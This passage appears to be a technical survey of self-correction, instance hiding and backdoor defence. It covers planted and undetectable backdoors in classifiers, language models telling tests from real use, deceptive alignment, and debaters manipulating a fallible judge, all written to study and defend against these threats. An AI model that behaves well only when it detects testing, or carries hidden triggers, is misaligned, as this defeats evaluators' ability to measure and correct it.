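Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, use a second copy instead. The verifier asks the first copy every question, then asks the second copy one of those questions, chosen at random. The second copy sees only that question, so it cannot adapt its answer to the others. If any of the first copy's answers to 20 questions differs from the answer the second copy would give, the verifier notices with probability at least 1/20.

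After 270 rounds of this, the chance of missing a departure in every round is below one in a million. This takes 5,670 queries, compared with 20 for a program the user already trusts to be a fixed function. The copies may communicate between rounds, because the 1/20 chance of catching a departure applies to each new round regardless of what happened before.

In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser use many more copies, so that each answers at most one question. The verifier puts each question to a randomly chosen group of copies and continues only if they all agree. A minority of copies could still give wrong answers, but a group is very unlikely to consist only of those copies.

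For a self-corrector, sending each query to a different fresh copy is enough. If kε is 0.04, the corrector needs 33 trials by the earlier calculation, or 66 queries if it makes two per trial. Making 66 copies of a machine would be expensive, but a user who has a network's weights can run the network 66 times from the same starting state.

Instance hiding can also be combined with a proof that the answer is right. *Instance-Hiding Proof Systems* (Beaver, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1993) shows that several provers can convince a verifier of the value of f(x) without learning x, for exactly those functions computable in nondeterministic exponential time. This class is very large, but the theorem allows the provers unlimited computing power.

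#### Mixing real queries with tests

Even a program that learns nothing about x can use its memory to answer correctly during testing and incorrectly afterwards. The user can prevent this by mixing real and test queries, if both have the same distribution.

The masking for group products makes it easy to hide the real input. Suppose a user wants a network to multiply one sequence of group elements. The user masks that sequence and 99 copies of a sequence of identity elements, using new random elements each time. The product of each masked identity sequence is its last random element, so the user knows those 99 answers in advance. All 100 queries are uniformly distributed, and the user sends them in random order.

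Whatever the network remembers, the chance that it answers the real query wrongly and all 99 tests correctly is at most 1%. Its answers cannot depend on the position of the real query, so if it gives exactly one wrong answer, the chance that this is the answer to the real query is 1/100. If it gives more than one, it fails at least one test. But requiring a perfect score is strict, since a network that makes random mistakes on 1% of queries would pass all 99 tests only 37% of the time.

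### When the inputs are only hard to tell apart

Exact hiding depends on a suitable identity for f. When f has no such identity, the user can try to make test inputs resemble real ones closely enough that no efficient algorithm can tell them apart.

Let R be the distribution of real inputs and T the distribution of test inputs. A *distinguisher* is an algorithm that reads an input and outputs 1 or 0. Its *advantage* is the difference between its chance of outputting 1 on an input from R and on one from T. Suppose that no efficient distinguisher has an advantage above δ, and that an efficient algorithm can recognize P's errors. The two error rates then differ by at most δ:

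1. Build a distinguisher that runs P on the input z and outputs 1 if P(z) is wrong.
2. On real inputs it outputs 1 with probability error(P, f, R). On test inputs it does so with probability error(P, f, T).
3. The distinguisher is efficient, because it only runs P and recognizes errors. Its advantage is therefore at most δ, so

|error(P, f, R) − error(P, f, T)| ≤ δ.

If P is wrong on 1% of test inputs and δ is 2%, P's error rate on real inputs is at most 3%, wherever the errors lie. If each query of a two-query corrector came from R, a trial would fail at most 6% of the time.

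#### Why errors must be recognizable

Without the second condition, the error rates can be as far apart as possible. Let n be the product of two large secret primes, and let f(x) indicate whether x is a square modulo n. A quantity called the Jacobi symbol rules out half of the candidates, but only half of the remaining numbers are squares. Modulo 21, for example, the remaining numbers are 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and 20, of which only 1, 4 and 16 are squares. For large n, no known classical algorithm can efficiently separate the squares from the non-squares without the secret primes. Goldwasser and Micali based their encryption scheme on this difficulty.

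Suppose the test inputs are random non-squares from this group, the real inputs are random squares, and P always answers "not a square". P then makes no errors on the tests but is wrong on every real input. If the standard assumption about this problem is correct, δ is practically zero. The bound doesn't apply because recognizing P's errors would require an efficient way to recognize squares.

The condition holds when answers are easy to check. For example, anyone can check a discrete logarithm by raising the generator to the proposed power, and Freivalds' algorithm checks a matrix product. But then the user could check every real answer. The bound is more useful when a checker exists but the user doesn't have it yet, or when the user can check a few thousand test inputs but not every real one. The proof requires only that an efficient checker exists. A slow trusted program for f can count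 as efficient if δ also covers distinguishers that run for that long.

Deliberate failures are easier to bound. If P contains a rule that uses the input to determine whether to give a deliberately wrong answer, that rule is itself a distinguisher, so it can fire at most δ more often on real inputs than on tests. This holds even if nobody can recognize the resulting errors in real use. If 1% of test answers are wrong and δ is 2%, deliberate errors affect at most 3% of real inputs. P's unintentional errors could still be more common on real inputs than on tests.

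#### Small differences add up

The bound applies to one input at a time. If P has memory, δ has to cover everything P receives in a session, because many weak clues can add up to a strong one.

Suppose a harmless feature appears in 50% of test inputs and 52% of real ones. A distinguisher that uses only this feature has an advantage of 2% on a single input. But over 10,000 inputs, the feature would appear about 5,000 times in a test session and 5,200 times in a real one, with a standard deviation of about 50. A program that classified a session as real whenever the count was above 5,100 would be right about 98% of the time. It could then answer correctly in almost every test session and fail in almost every real one. Fresh sessions prevent this. Mixing real and test inputs in the same session also prevents it, provided the program can't use the accumulated examples to identify individual real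 inputs.

A user also can't establish δ by trying a few distinguishers. If a small classifier fails to separate the two kinds of input, that shows only that this classifier has a low advantage. The bound needs a δ that covers distinguishers at least as capable as P, and a large network may detect differences that the small one misses.

### Hiding inputs from a neural network

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A user can encrypt an image, send it to a company that runs a classifier, and decrypt the label that comes back. The company never sees the unencrypted image or label.

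The calculation is slow because encrypted arithmetic works on very large numbers and adds noise that the system must periodically remove. It also directly supports only operations such as addition and multiplication, so the system must approximate the network's other functions with polynomials. In 2022, Eunsang Lee and colleagues took about 38 minutes on a single processor thread to run a 20-layer network under encryption on one 32 × 32 pixel image. Without encryption, a network of that size takes a fraction of a second.

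Encryption also doesn't correct the network's own errors. The encrypted calculation produces the same answer as the ordinary one, up to small approximation errors, so a network that labels a husky "wolf" will return an encrypted "wolf". Encryption prevents the company from looking at an input and then changing the answer, but a backdoor in the weights can still take effect. To avoid errors and backdoors, the user has to change the input that the network processes, as a random self-reduction does.

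In 2020, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues proposed *InstaHide*, an attempt to let people train a shared network without revealing their private images. The method, named after instance hiding, blended each private image with several others and then flipped the signs of the pixel values at random.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues broke the scheme within months. They took absolute values to remove the effect of the sign flips, trained a network to recognize which blended images contained the same private picture, and then solved for the originals. Unlike the masking of group products, the blending was not proven to produce a result independent of the input.

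Any disguise that leaves a picture recognizable to a classifier also gives the classifier enough information to fail on particular classes. For example, a network that can recognize a disguised husky can fail on huskies, even if it cannot tell which husky the user photographed.

Language models can often tell tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, since replaced by newer models, rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. This implies that, at some cutoff, its ratings would flag test transcripts at least 42 percentage points more often than real ones. If the error rate measured in tests were 1%, the guaranteed upper limit on the real error rate would therefore be at least 43%.

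## Correcting a model that may contain planted errors

In the worst case, a user who buys a model from an untrusted supplier has no practical way to find planted errors before using it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a supplier who trains a classifier for a client. In its example, a bank buys a model for approving loans. The supplier keeps a secret key, and anyone who has it can get an application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

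One of their results applies to any classifier, as long as the bank can only send inputs and read outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, so the bank's accuracy tests will look normal. Backdoors of this kind can also survive further training.

A second result holds even when the bank can inspect the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It covers two simple kinds of network, each with a single layer of random features. The supplier runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can then tell the altered network from an honestly trained one, provided certain mathematical problems are hard. For one kind of network, these problems involve lattices. For the other, the problem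 is finding a clique hidden in a random graph. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies deep networks.

Such backdoors also limit what inspectors can learn about a classifier's adversarial examples. If a training method normally produces perfectly robust classifiers but allows an undetectable backdoor, a supplier can use the backdoor to make a classifier that has an adversarial example near every input but looks just as robust as a normal one.

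These results rule out detecting planted errors, but a self-corrector doesn't need to detect them. The two-sided split for multiplication corrected a program that misread 7 as 8, without identifying which row contained the errors.

### Replacing the model with a canonical one

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this idea to machine learning in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They define a backdoor broadly, as any procedure that maliciously chooses among the many models with an error rate of at most ε₀ on natural inputs. Their defense prevents the supplier from making this choice.

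The defender specifies a *canonical* model, or a distribution of models, that they would be happy to use. This could be the model their own honest training would have produced. It may depend on the true labels but not on the supplied model P. A *mitigator* is an algorithm that can query P and, in some versions, draw labeled examples. The mitigator is secure if its output is practically the same as the canonical model for every P with an error rate of at most ε₀. It then produces the same output from an honest tax model as from one with a secret list of favored people, so the list has no effect.

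The canonical model can still make mistakes. If the tax authority's own training would have produced a 90% accurate model, the canonical model may also be wrong on 10% of filings, but the supplier cannot choose which ones.

The guarantee requires P to be accurate on average, which the user can check with a number of labeled examples proportional to 1/ε₀². It also requires the true labels to have some known structure, such as being close to a linear function of the input. This structure is the only security assumption, because the user may have no way to check it. The assumption is reasonable if the supplier controls the model but not the facts the model is supposed to predict. The user doesn't have to assume anything about how the supplier built P or where its errors lie.

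A mitigator must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the user could discard P and train a replacement. A *global* mitigator outputs a clean model. A *local* mitigator, like a self-corrector, outputs only the answer for one input x*, which can take much less work.

### Correcting linear functions of real numbers

The first local mitigator works when the labels are close to a linear function h of n real numbers, possibly with a constant added. The inputs are drawn uniformly from a bounded convex set, such as a ball of radius 1.

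The classical corrector draws a uniform point u and computes P(u) + P(x* − u). In modular arithmetic, x* − u is also uniform because values wrap around. In a ball, x* − u isn't uniform and may not be a valid input. If x* lies on the surface of a 100-dimensional ball, x* − u falls inside the ball for fewer than one in a million choices of u. A user who kept only those choices would send every query to the same tiny region, and a supplier could fill that region with errors without noticeably changing P's accuracy.

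Goldwasser and colleagues use *correlated sampling* instead, which produces two uniform points on a line through x*:

1. Draw a point x uniformly from the set.
2. Draw the line from x* through x to the boundary, and let t be its length.
3. Draw a random number v between 0 and 1, and place a second point x′ on the line at distance t·v^(1/n) from x*.
4. Query P at x and x′. If their distances from x* are r and r′, extrapolate to x* by computing [r′P(x) − rP(x′)] / (r′ − r).
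5. Discard the trial if the points are so close together that the formula multiplies P(x′) by more than 4n. Repeat with new points, and return the median of the results.

Along the line, h equals h(x*) plus a multiple of the distance from x*, so two correct answers give h(x*) exactly. A median replaces the majority vote because approximate answers are rarely identical.

Choosing x′ uniformly along the line in step 3 would put far too many queries near x*. Suppose x* is the center of the ball. The volume within distance r of the center is proportional to rⁿ, so the distance from the center to a point chosen uniformly from the ball has density nr^(n−1). In 100 dimensions, the chance that such a point lies within half the radius of the center is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. A point chosen uniformly along the radius would lie there half of the time. A supplier could therefore make P wrong throughout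 this inner region without measurably affecting its accuracy, and spoil about half of the trials.

The same reasoning applies to any convex set and any x*. A narrow cone with its tip at x* has a cross-section proportional to r^(n−1) at distance r. The first point's direction from x* has the right probability, and the second point lies in the same direction at a new distance drawn from the right density. Each point, taken alone, is therefore uniform over the set, but the two are correlated because they share a direction.

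The guarantee requires both P and h to be within δ/(20n) of the labels on at least 99% of inputs. Then, for every x*, the median over 320s trials is within δ of h(x*), except with probability at most 4e⁻ˢ. 5,120 trials are enough to keep the chance of failure below one in a million, however many dimensions the inputs have. The method needs labeled examples only to check P's accuracy, whereas learning a new linear function would take a number of examples at least proportional to n.

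### How small errors grow

The factor of 20n in the guarantee arises because extrapolation magnifies errors in the model's answers. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so the two queries tend to be far from x* and close to each other. In 100 dimensions, a typical pair might lie 98.6% and 99.7% of the way along the line. The corrected value is then about 91.5 times the first answer minus 90.5 times the second. If one answer is 0.001 too high and the other 0.001 too low, the corrected value is off by 0.18.

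In the basic method, a supplier can use small systematic errors in P to place the corrected answer anywhere within the permitted error of δ. Rounding can hide most of this influence. For example, the user can add a random offset and then round down to a multiple of 20δ. Two answers within δ of each other then round to the same value at least 95% of the time, but the rounding can add an error of up to 20δ.

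Goldwasser and colleagues also give an unbiased version for labels equal to h plus independent, symmetric noise. It compares P with labeled examples at random points, estimates how much P's errors shift the extrapolated answers, and subtracts the shift. It then divides the results into batches, takes the median of each batch, and averages the medians. The more common method, a median of averages, would fail if many of the results were badly wrong. If a third of them were, more than half of the batches would contain a bad value even with only two results per batch.

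With about √n · ln n labeled examples, this version turns an error of δ/n into one of δ/n^(1/10), so the error grows by a factor of n^(9/10) instead of n. But the theorem's formula gives this bound only when n is above 10⁵¹. For models of realistic size, the benefit is the lack of bias.

Errors can grow much more when the function is a polynomial. For a polynomial of degree d, the corrector draws d + 1 points on a line through x*, each uniform over the set, and interpolates. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas relearning the polynomial would take n^Ω(d) examples, which is n to a power at least proportional to d. But the theorem allows small errors to grow by a factor of 4(80nd²)ᵈ, which is n^O(d) when d is not too large. For a quadratic in 100 dimensions, this factor is about four billion, so P would have to be accurate to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on most inputs to guarantee an answer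 within 0.1. An earlier corrector by Arora and colleagues works without knowing the input distribution, but its factor is exponentially larger.

Interpolation over a finite field avoids this problem because each answer is either exactly right or wrong. Over the real numbers, no method can avoid it entirely. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this with two polynomials of even degree d on the unit ball. One is zero everywhere, and the other is (1 − |x|²)^(d/2), where |x| is the distance from the center. They differ by 1 at the center, but in 100 dimensions with d = 4, they differ by less than 0.01 on 99.5% of the ball. If P always returns 0, it is an accurate model of both, so a corrector that relies on P's answers can't tell which polynomial is the target and must be off by at least 1/2 at the center for one of them.

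In general, this example forces errors to grow by a factor of at least n^(d/4). The proof applies to correctors that must recover the true function, a stricter requirement than producing a canonical answer. Linear functions have a milder version of the problem. The first coordinate of a point has absolute value below 0.3 on more than 99% of the 100-dimensional unit ball, but it equals 1 at one point on the surface. A model of this function that always returns 0 therefore looks fairly accurate but is off by 1 at that point.

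### Boolean functions and the Goldreich–Levin algorithm

The global mitigator works on strings of n entries, each 1 or −1, with uniform inputs. It relies on Fourier analysis, which writes a function on such strings as a weighted sum of parities. The parity χ_S(x) is the product of the entries of x at the positions in a set S. Its weight, or *Fourier coefficient*, is the average of h(x)χ_S(x) over all strings. For example, the majority of three entries is

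½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is *τ-heavy* if each of its coefficients is either zero or at least τ in size. The majority function is ½-heavy. If the labels are close to a τ-heavy function and P is accurate enough, the mitigator can build a clean model in two stages:

1. Query P to find every set S for which P has a large coefficient.
2. Estimate the coefficients of those sets from new labeled examples, and use the resulting sum as the new model. For yes-or-no labels, output the sign of the sum.

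There are 2ⁿ possible sets, too many to check one by one. The *Goldreich–Levin algorithm* (1989) searches them in groups. It starts with all the sets in one group and splits them by whether they contain position 1, then position 2, and so on. After each split, it estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each group and drops the groups whose sum is too small. The squared coefficients of a function with values 1 and −1 add up to 1, so at most 4/τ² sets can have coefficients of size τ/2 or more, and few groups survive.

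To estimate a group's total after k splits, the algorithm queries P at pairs of strings that have the same random entries after position k and independent random entries before it. It multiplies the two answers, adjusts the sign according to the group, and averages over many pairs. Each query on its own is uniform over all strings, so the supplier gains nothing by choosing where to place the errors.

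Suppose the target is the majority of positions 3, 7 and 12 in a string of 30 entries. The theorem holds even if P is wrong on one input in 576, or almost 1.9 million of the roughly one billion strings. Wherever these errors lie, they change each of P's coefficients by at most 0.0035. P's coefficients therefore stay close to ½ in size on the target's four sets and close to zero on all others, so the search finds exactly those four sets. About 500 labeled examples are then enough to estimate the four coefficients to within ¼, with about a one-in-a-million chance of failure. That is precise enough for the sign of the sum to be right on every string.

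P affects the new model only through the list of sets, and every sufficiently accurate P gives the same list. The output distribution is therefore almost exactly the same whether or not the supplier planted errors in P. This guarantee is stronger than the one for linear functions, where the supplier keeps some influence within the error δ.

The method needs the accuracy requirement because if P's mean squared error could be as large as τ², a supplier could leave out one coefficient of size τ, and the search would miss it. The missing coefficient would then depend on P, so the output would no longer be canonical.

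A user could easily learn the majority of three entries without using P, so Goldwasser and colleagues give a harder case, Boolean functions of degree log₂ n, which include decision trees of that depth. For 1,024 entries, the degree is 10, and the standard way to learn such functions from random examples is to estimate a coefficient for every set of up to 10 positions. There are more than 10²³ such sets. Researchers conjecture that no method can learn these functions in polynomial time from random examples alone, but the mitigator can do so by querying P.

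However, these functions are only guaranteed to be (2/n)-heavy. For 1,024 entries, the theorem therefore requires P to be wrong on at most about one input in 38 million. The number of labeled examples required also grows roughly as n⁴. The result shows that removing a backdoor can be fundamentally easier than learning, but few trained models would meet its conditions.

### Why the labels need some structure

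Without assumptions about the distribution, a mitigator cannot in general do better than learning again from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues derive this from a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman. If a learning algorithm works for every input distribution and can query the true labels, a learner without queries can match it up to constant factors. The learner draws a large random sample and runs the algorithm as if the sample were the entire domain. It already knows every label in the sample, so it can answer the algorithm's queries itself. Even a P that always answered correctly would provide only queries of this kind, so it couldn't make mitigation more efficient than learning.

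Feldman's argument doesn't apply when the inputs are known to be uniform over a large domain, because the sample is not uniform over that domain. But uniform inputs alone don't give a mitigator an advantage over a learner. If every label were set by an independent coin toss, the labels at other inputs would give no information about the label at x*. A mitigator could only store the labels it had seen and guess the rest, and a learner with a similar number of labeled examples could do the same.

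The useful cases lie between these extremes, where the labels follow a known rule that links different inputs. The tax model isn't known to be one of them, because tax filings are not uniform over a convex set and nobody has shown that fraud is close to a low-degree polynomial of the numbers on a form. Goldwasser and colleagues report no experiments and leave open whether common real-world data have suitable structure, and whether a defender could do better by using the network's architecture or weights.

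### When the attacker cannot choose the input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, reverse the roles. In the work of Goldwasser and colleagues, nature chooses the labels and the attacker may choose x*. Here the attacker chooses the function and the input distribution, but chance chooses the input:

1. The attacker picks a distribution and an original yes-or-no function from a known class.
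2. Chance draws an input x* from the distribution, called the *trigger*.
3. The attacker picks an altered function from the same class. It must differ from the original at x* but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a new random input or the altered function with x*, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

The defender gets a full description of the function, such as a network's weights, but no correct labels. The task is to judge one input at the moment of use, which may be possible even though detecting a backdoor in the model as a whole is impossible.

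The order of the steps matters. For example, if the functions equal 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, an attacker who knew x* in advance could put the original function's 1 at x* and the altered function's 1 at some other random point. The defender would almost always see a function with one special point and an unrelated input, so the two cases would look the same.

When the trigger is random and computing time is unlimited, the defender's success depends on the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender can win with probability close to 1 exactly when ε is much smaller than one divided by this dimension. The winning strategy is again a vote:

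1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the function received.
2. Use a learning algorithm to predict the label of the suspicious input from these examples alone.
3. Repeat with new samples, and reject the input if most predictions disagree with the function's own answer.

In at least 80% of samples, the altered function agrees with the original on every input, so the predictions usually match the original. Linear classifiers on 100-bit strings have a VC dimension of 101. If ε is one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and with enough repetitions the defender wins more than 99.8% of the time.

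The general version of this strategy takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. An attacker can scramble the circuit so that a defender can't detect the change at x* from the circuit's description, even when looking at x*.

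For some classes of functions, a defender can do better by examining how the function reaches its answer than by learning the function. A decision tree reads one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. When inputs are uniform, the defender only has to check the leaf's depth. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more at most 0.1% of the time. Suppose an altered tree differs from the original on no more than one input in 2⁴⁰, including a random trigger x*. The bits that the two trees read on x* determine both answers, so the trees disagree on every input that shares those bits. The depths of the two leaves must therefore add up to at least 40. Because x* is random, the original tree's leaf is probably shallow, so the altered tree's leaf must be deep. The defender can catch nearly all triggers by rejecting every input that reaches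 a leaf at depth 20 or more in the altered tree.

Christiano and colleagues study this game as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves cooperatively during training but not when it recognizes that training is over. They note that the analogy is imperfect because the game uses a random trigger, while nothing forces a deceptive model to misbehave on randomly chosen inputs. They are also wary of defenses that train a new model, since a similar training process would have produced the deception. They see more promise in methods like the leaf-depth check, which could in principle detect the mechanism a model uses to recognize that training is over.

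## Protocols that let an opponent choose the errors

The classical corrector works wherever an opponent puts the errors, as long as they are in place before the first query. It doesn't protect against an opponent who adds errors between queries, and it doesn't apply to functions without a random self-reduction. Some protocols for these two cases also let an opponent place the errors, and assume only that their number is limited.

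### Spoiling the next query

Kalemaj, Raskhodnikova and Varma (2021), in *Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures*, study testers whose opponent can erase up to t values of a function after each answer. One of their examples is a tax fraud investigation in which the suspect tries to block access to the evidence. The opponent knows the tester's code and all its queries so far, but not its future coin tosses. In a harder version, the opponent replaces values with wrong ones instead of erasing them.

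The classical linearity test for bit strings queries x, y and x ⊕ y, and checks whether the first two answers add up to the third. An opponent that has seen x and y knows the third query and can corrupt its answer. Each query is individually uniform, but Kelman, Meir and colleagues (2025) note in *Homomorphism Testing with Resilience to Online Manipulations* that this doesn't help when the first two queries determine the third. The multiplication program that stored each query to fail at 20 exploited the same weakness.

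The repair is to make the last query hard to predict. Ben-Eliezer, Kelman and colleagues (2023), in *Property Testing with Online Adversaries*, give a simple version:

1. Query m uniformly random strings.
2. Pick a random half of them, and query the sum of that half.
3. Reject if the answer differs from the sum of the earlier answers for that half.
4. Repeat with new strings.

Suppose the tester should reject any function that differs from every linear function on at least 1% of inputs, and the opponent spoils 1,000 values after each query. The paper's formulas then give m = 44 and 12 repetitions, for a total of 540 queries. The opponent can spoil at most 540,000 values, but there are about 2.1 trillion ways to choose half of 44 strings. If the strings are long enough that different choices rarely have the same sum, the chance that a given final query hits a spoiled value is below one in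 a million.

Checks that use longer sums also detect errors more often. If a function differs from every linear function on at least a share ε of inputs, a check that adds k random strings detects this with probability at least kε/2 or 1/4, whichever is smaller. The full test needs on the order of 1/ε or log t queries, whichever is larger. The original test by Kalemaj and colleagues used sums of random subsets of varying size and needed on the order of (1/ε) log(t/ε) queries.

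Kalemaj and colleagues prove that every tester needs more than log₂ t queries. With log₂ t or fewer, the opponent can erase every sum of the earlier queries. The tester then gets values only at points none of which is a sum of others, and some linear function fits whatever values it gets.

Each sum must have an even number of strings. The function that returns the opposite of a string's first bit is far from linear, but it passes every check with an odd number of strings because the extra 1s cancel. Modular arithmetic has a similar problem. The function 7x + 1 modulo 101 isn't linear, but it passes every check that adds 102 numbers, because the 102 extra 1s sum to 1 modulo 101. Kelman and colleagues solve this by randomly choosing whether to add or subtract each number. Their test works for every finite group and uses on the order of 1/ε + log t queries.

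### What the repair requires

A corrector can hide its last query in the same way. To find f(x) for a linear function f of bit strings, it queries 20 random strings, picks ten of them at random, adds their sum to x and queries the result. The answers to this last query and the ten chosen ones add up to f(x) if all eleven are right. The corrector has 184,756 ways to pick the ten strings. An opponent who adds 100 errors after each query has added 2,000 before the last one, enough to spoil about 1.1% of the possible last queries. If P was already wrong on 2% of inputs, a trial fails at most 11 × 2% + 1.1%, or about 23%, of the time, so a vote over trials still works.

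This protection depends on the opponent having to add errors one at a time. A program with memory could instead answer wrongly whenever the new query is x plus a sum of earlier queries. It can check that condition quickly with ordinary linear algebra, and with 20 stored strings the rule covers about a million inputs, including every possible last query. A limit on t is therefore more plausible for someone altering records than for a program that computes its answers. Sending each query to a fresh copy is safer against such a program.

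*On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (Arora, Kelman and Meir, 2024) proves that testing is impossible if t is above 20ε² times the number of inputs, which means the opponent can spoil 0.2% of all inputs after each query when ε is 1%. For large t below roughly this limit, the paper's tester makes only uniformly random queries, which the opponent cannot predict. About n of these are enough to determine a linear function of n bits, which the tester then compares with P on further random inputs.

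Polynomials are harder to test because their identities involve more points. In *Optimal Testing of Reed-Muller Codes with an Online Adversary*, Kelman, Meir and Zheng (2026) query random points inside a randomly chosen subspace. For polynomials of degree d over a fixed field, the number of queries grows roughly as (log t / d)ᵈ, and they prove a nearly matching lower bound.

Kalemaj and colleagues show that even t = 1 makes some properties impossible to test, including whether a list of numbers is in increasing order. In the list 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, …, each number is out of order with only one neighbor. When the tester looks at a number, the opponent erases that neighbor, so the tester never sees a pair in the wrong order. Linear functions, by contrast, are testable because each value takes part in a huge number of checks. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues make it possible again to test whether a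 list is sorted by letting the tester send two queries at once, before the opponent can react.

### A fallible judge in AI debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *AI debate*, in which two AI systems argue about an answer that is too complicated for a human judge to check alone. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract. Reading every passage carefully would take the judge too long, but the debaters can narrow their disagreement to one passage that the judge can read.

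In theoretical work, debate is a shortcut for a large computation in which the judge would answer questions about every small part of a problem. Irving points out that even the full computation can give a wrong result if the judge is systematically biased. Human judgment also has no known random self-reduction, so a self-corrector can't repair the judge's answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), therefore lists sufficiently reliable human input among its assumptions.

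Irving, who works at AISI, suggested a weaker assumption in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). It says that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, but nobody knows which questions. To make debate safe under this assumption, Irving changes the rules for a debate in which Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it:

1. Bob chooses a classifier that marks some questions as rejected.
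2. The classifier may reject at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ.
3. If the debate puts a rejected question to the judge, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other.

Suppose Alice's statement is false and the judge's errors are within the limit. Bob can reject exactly the questions that the judge gets wrong and supply the right answers. The debate then proceeds as if the judge made no errors, and Alice loses.

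Bob can also use the rule dishonestly to attack a true statement. Alice can therefore win in equilibrium if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of questions. If every argument for a true statement depends on a few questions whose answers Bob can rewrite, Alice loses even if the judge would have answered all of them correctly.

Irving gives this equilibrium for debaters with unlimited computing power. Debaters with limited power can reject only sets of questions that they can describe efficiently, and the judge's errors may not form such a set. Irving is unsure what guarantee would remain.

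Even writing down the classifier is a problem, since it has to cover every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the debaters see the statement but before they start to argue. The protocol asks Cliff whether Bob may rewrite the answer to a question, then resets Cliff to the saved state so that earlier questions can't influence later decisions. It also draws sample questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out in advance which questions will matter, and that could be very hard. Irving would prefer to build up the classifier during the debate, but has no method for this because different branches of the argument can lead to the same question.

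### Debaters who choose the questions

Irving's main objection to his own proposal is that it leaves the distribution μ unspecified. It could be the distribution of questions people normally answer, or of questions trained debaters put to the judge. A judge who is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong on nearly all the questions in a debate if the debaters steer towards that 1%. The density-ratio bound for a corrector's queries doesn't help here, because the ratio between the two distributions could be enormous.

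If μ is the natural distribution, the rejection rule would in principle let an ideal Bob rewrite all the answers in such a debate. He could then stop Alice from winning with false statements, but he could block true ones just as easily. If μ is the distribution of questions in actual debates, Bob can rewrite only a small share of the answers. The developer can sample from this distribution because the debaters' behavior reveals it, but must then assume that the judge is accurate on unusual questions that the debaters chose in order to win.

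The judge's error set may not be fixed either. In a comment on the post, Roger Dearnaley points out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction. A debater who can manipulate the judge could cause new errors as well as find existing ones.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised two further objections in the comments. One was that nobody can measure ε on questions without a source of correct answers. Irving replied that a developer could sometimes get more accurate answers from larger, more expert teams with more time, and compare the judge's answers with theirs. The comparison also requires knowing μ, which is hard. Another option is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving called this less than ideal. It finds the largest error rate the protocol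 can allow for while the system remains useful, which may be lower than the judge's real error rate.

Dai's other objection was that some questions depend on very few answers. He imagined replacing the judge with a device that can always determine whether a computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. Bob could therefore reject every relevant question, and Alice could win only if she could prove her claim without the device. Irving's reply didn't address this example. The version with Cliff doesn't avoid the problem, since Bob sees the statement before the protocol makes the copy.

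### Later protocols for sensitive arguments

Irving's post mentioned forthcoming work on debaters with limited computing power. A month later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presented a protocol in which Alice breaks a claim into smaller ones and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. It requires *stability*, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't affect the conclusion. According to AISI's safety case sketch, the protocol returns no answer when stability fails, so instability makes it less useful but not less safe. The protocol still needs the assumption about the judge, who answers the question at the end of the debate.

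Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a more precise account of arguments that depend on too few answers. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 of them do, but the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66. Bob then has at least a 1/4 chance of finding an error by checking one of them at random. If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, she may be wrong about only one, and Bob's chance may be only 1/50.

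In their protocol, Bob can object that Alice's argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that claim. If Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false claim at each of d levels, he reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. When ρ is 4 and d is 5, this minimum is one in 1,024, so the chance that all 5,000 of 5,000 runs would miss the error is less than 1%. Checking every branch, with 99 papers or claims at each level, would take about 9.5 billion judgments.

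Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only query the judge and knows nothing about how the judge's answers are related. Their result doesn't remove Dai's problem, because a true claim still loses if every available argument for it is too sensitive. The protocol also accepts the judge's final answer as correct, so it doesn't protect against the judge's errors.

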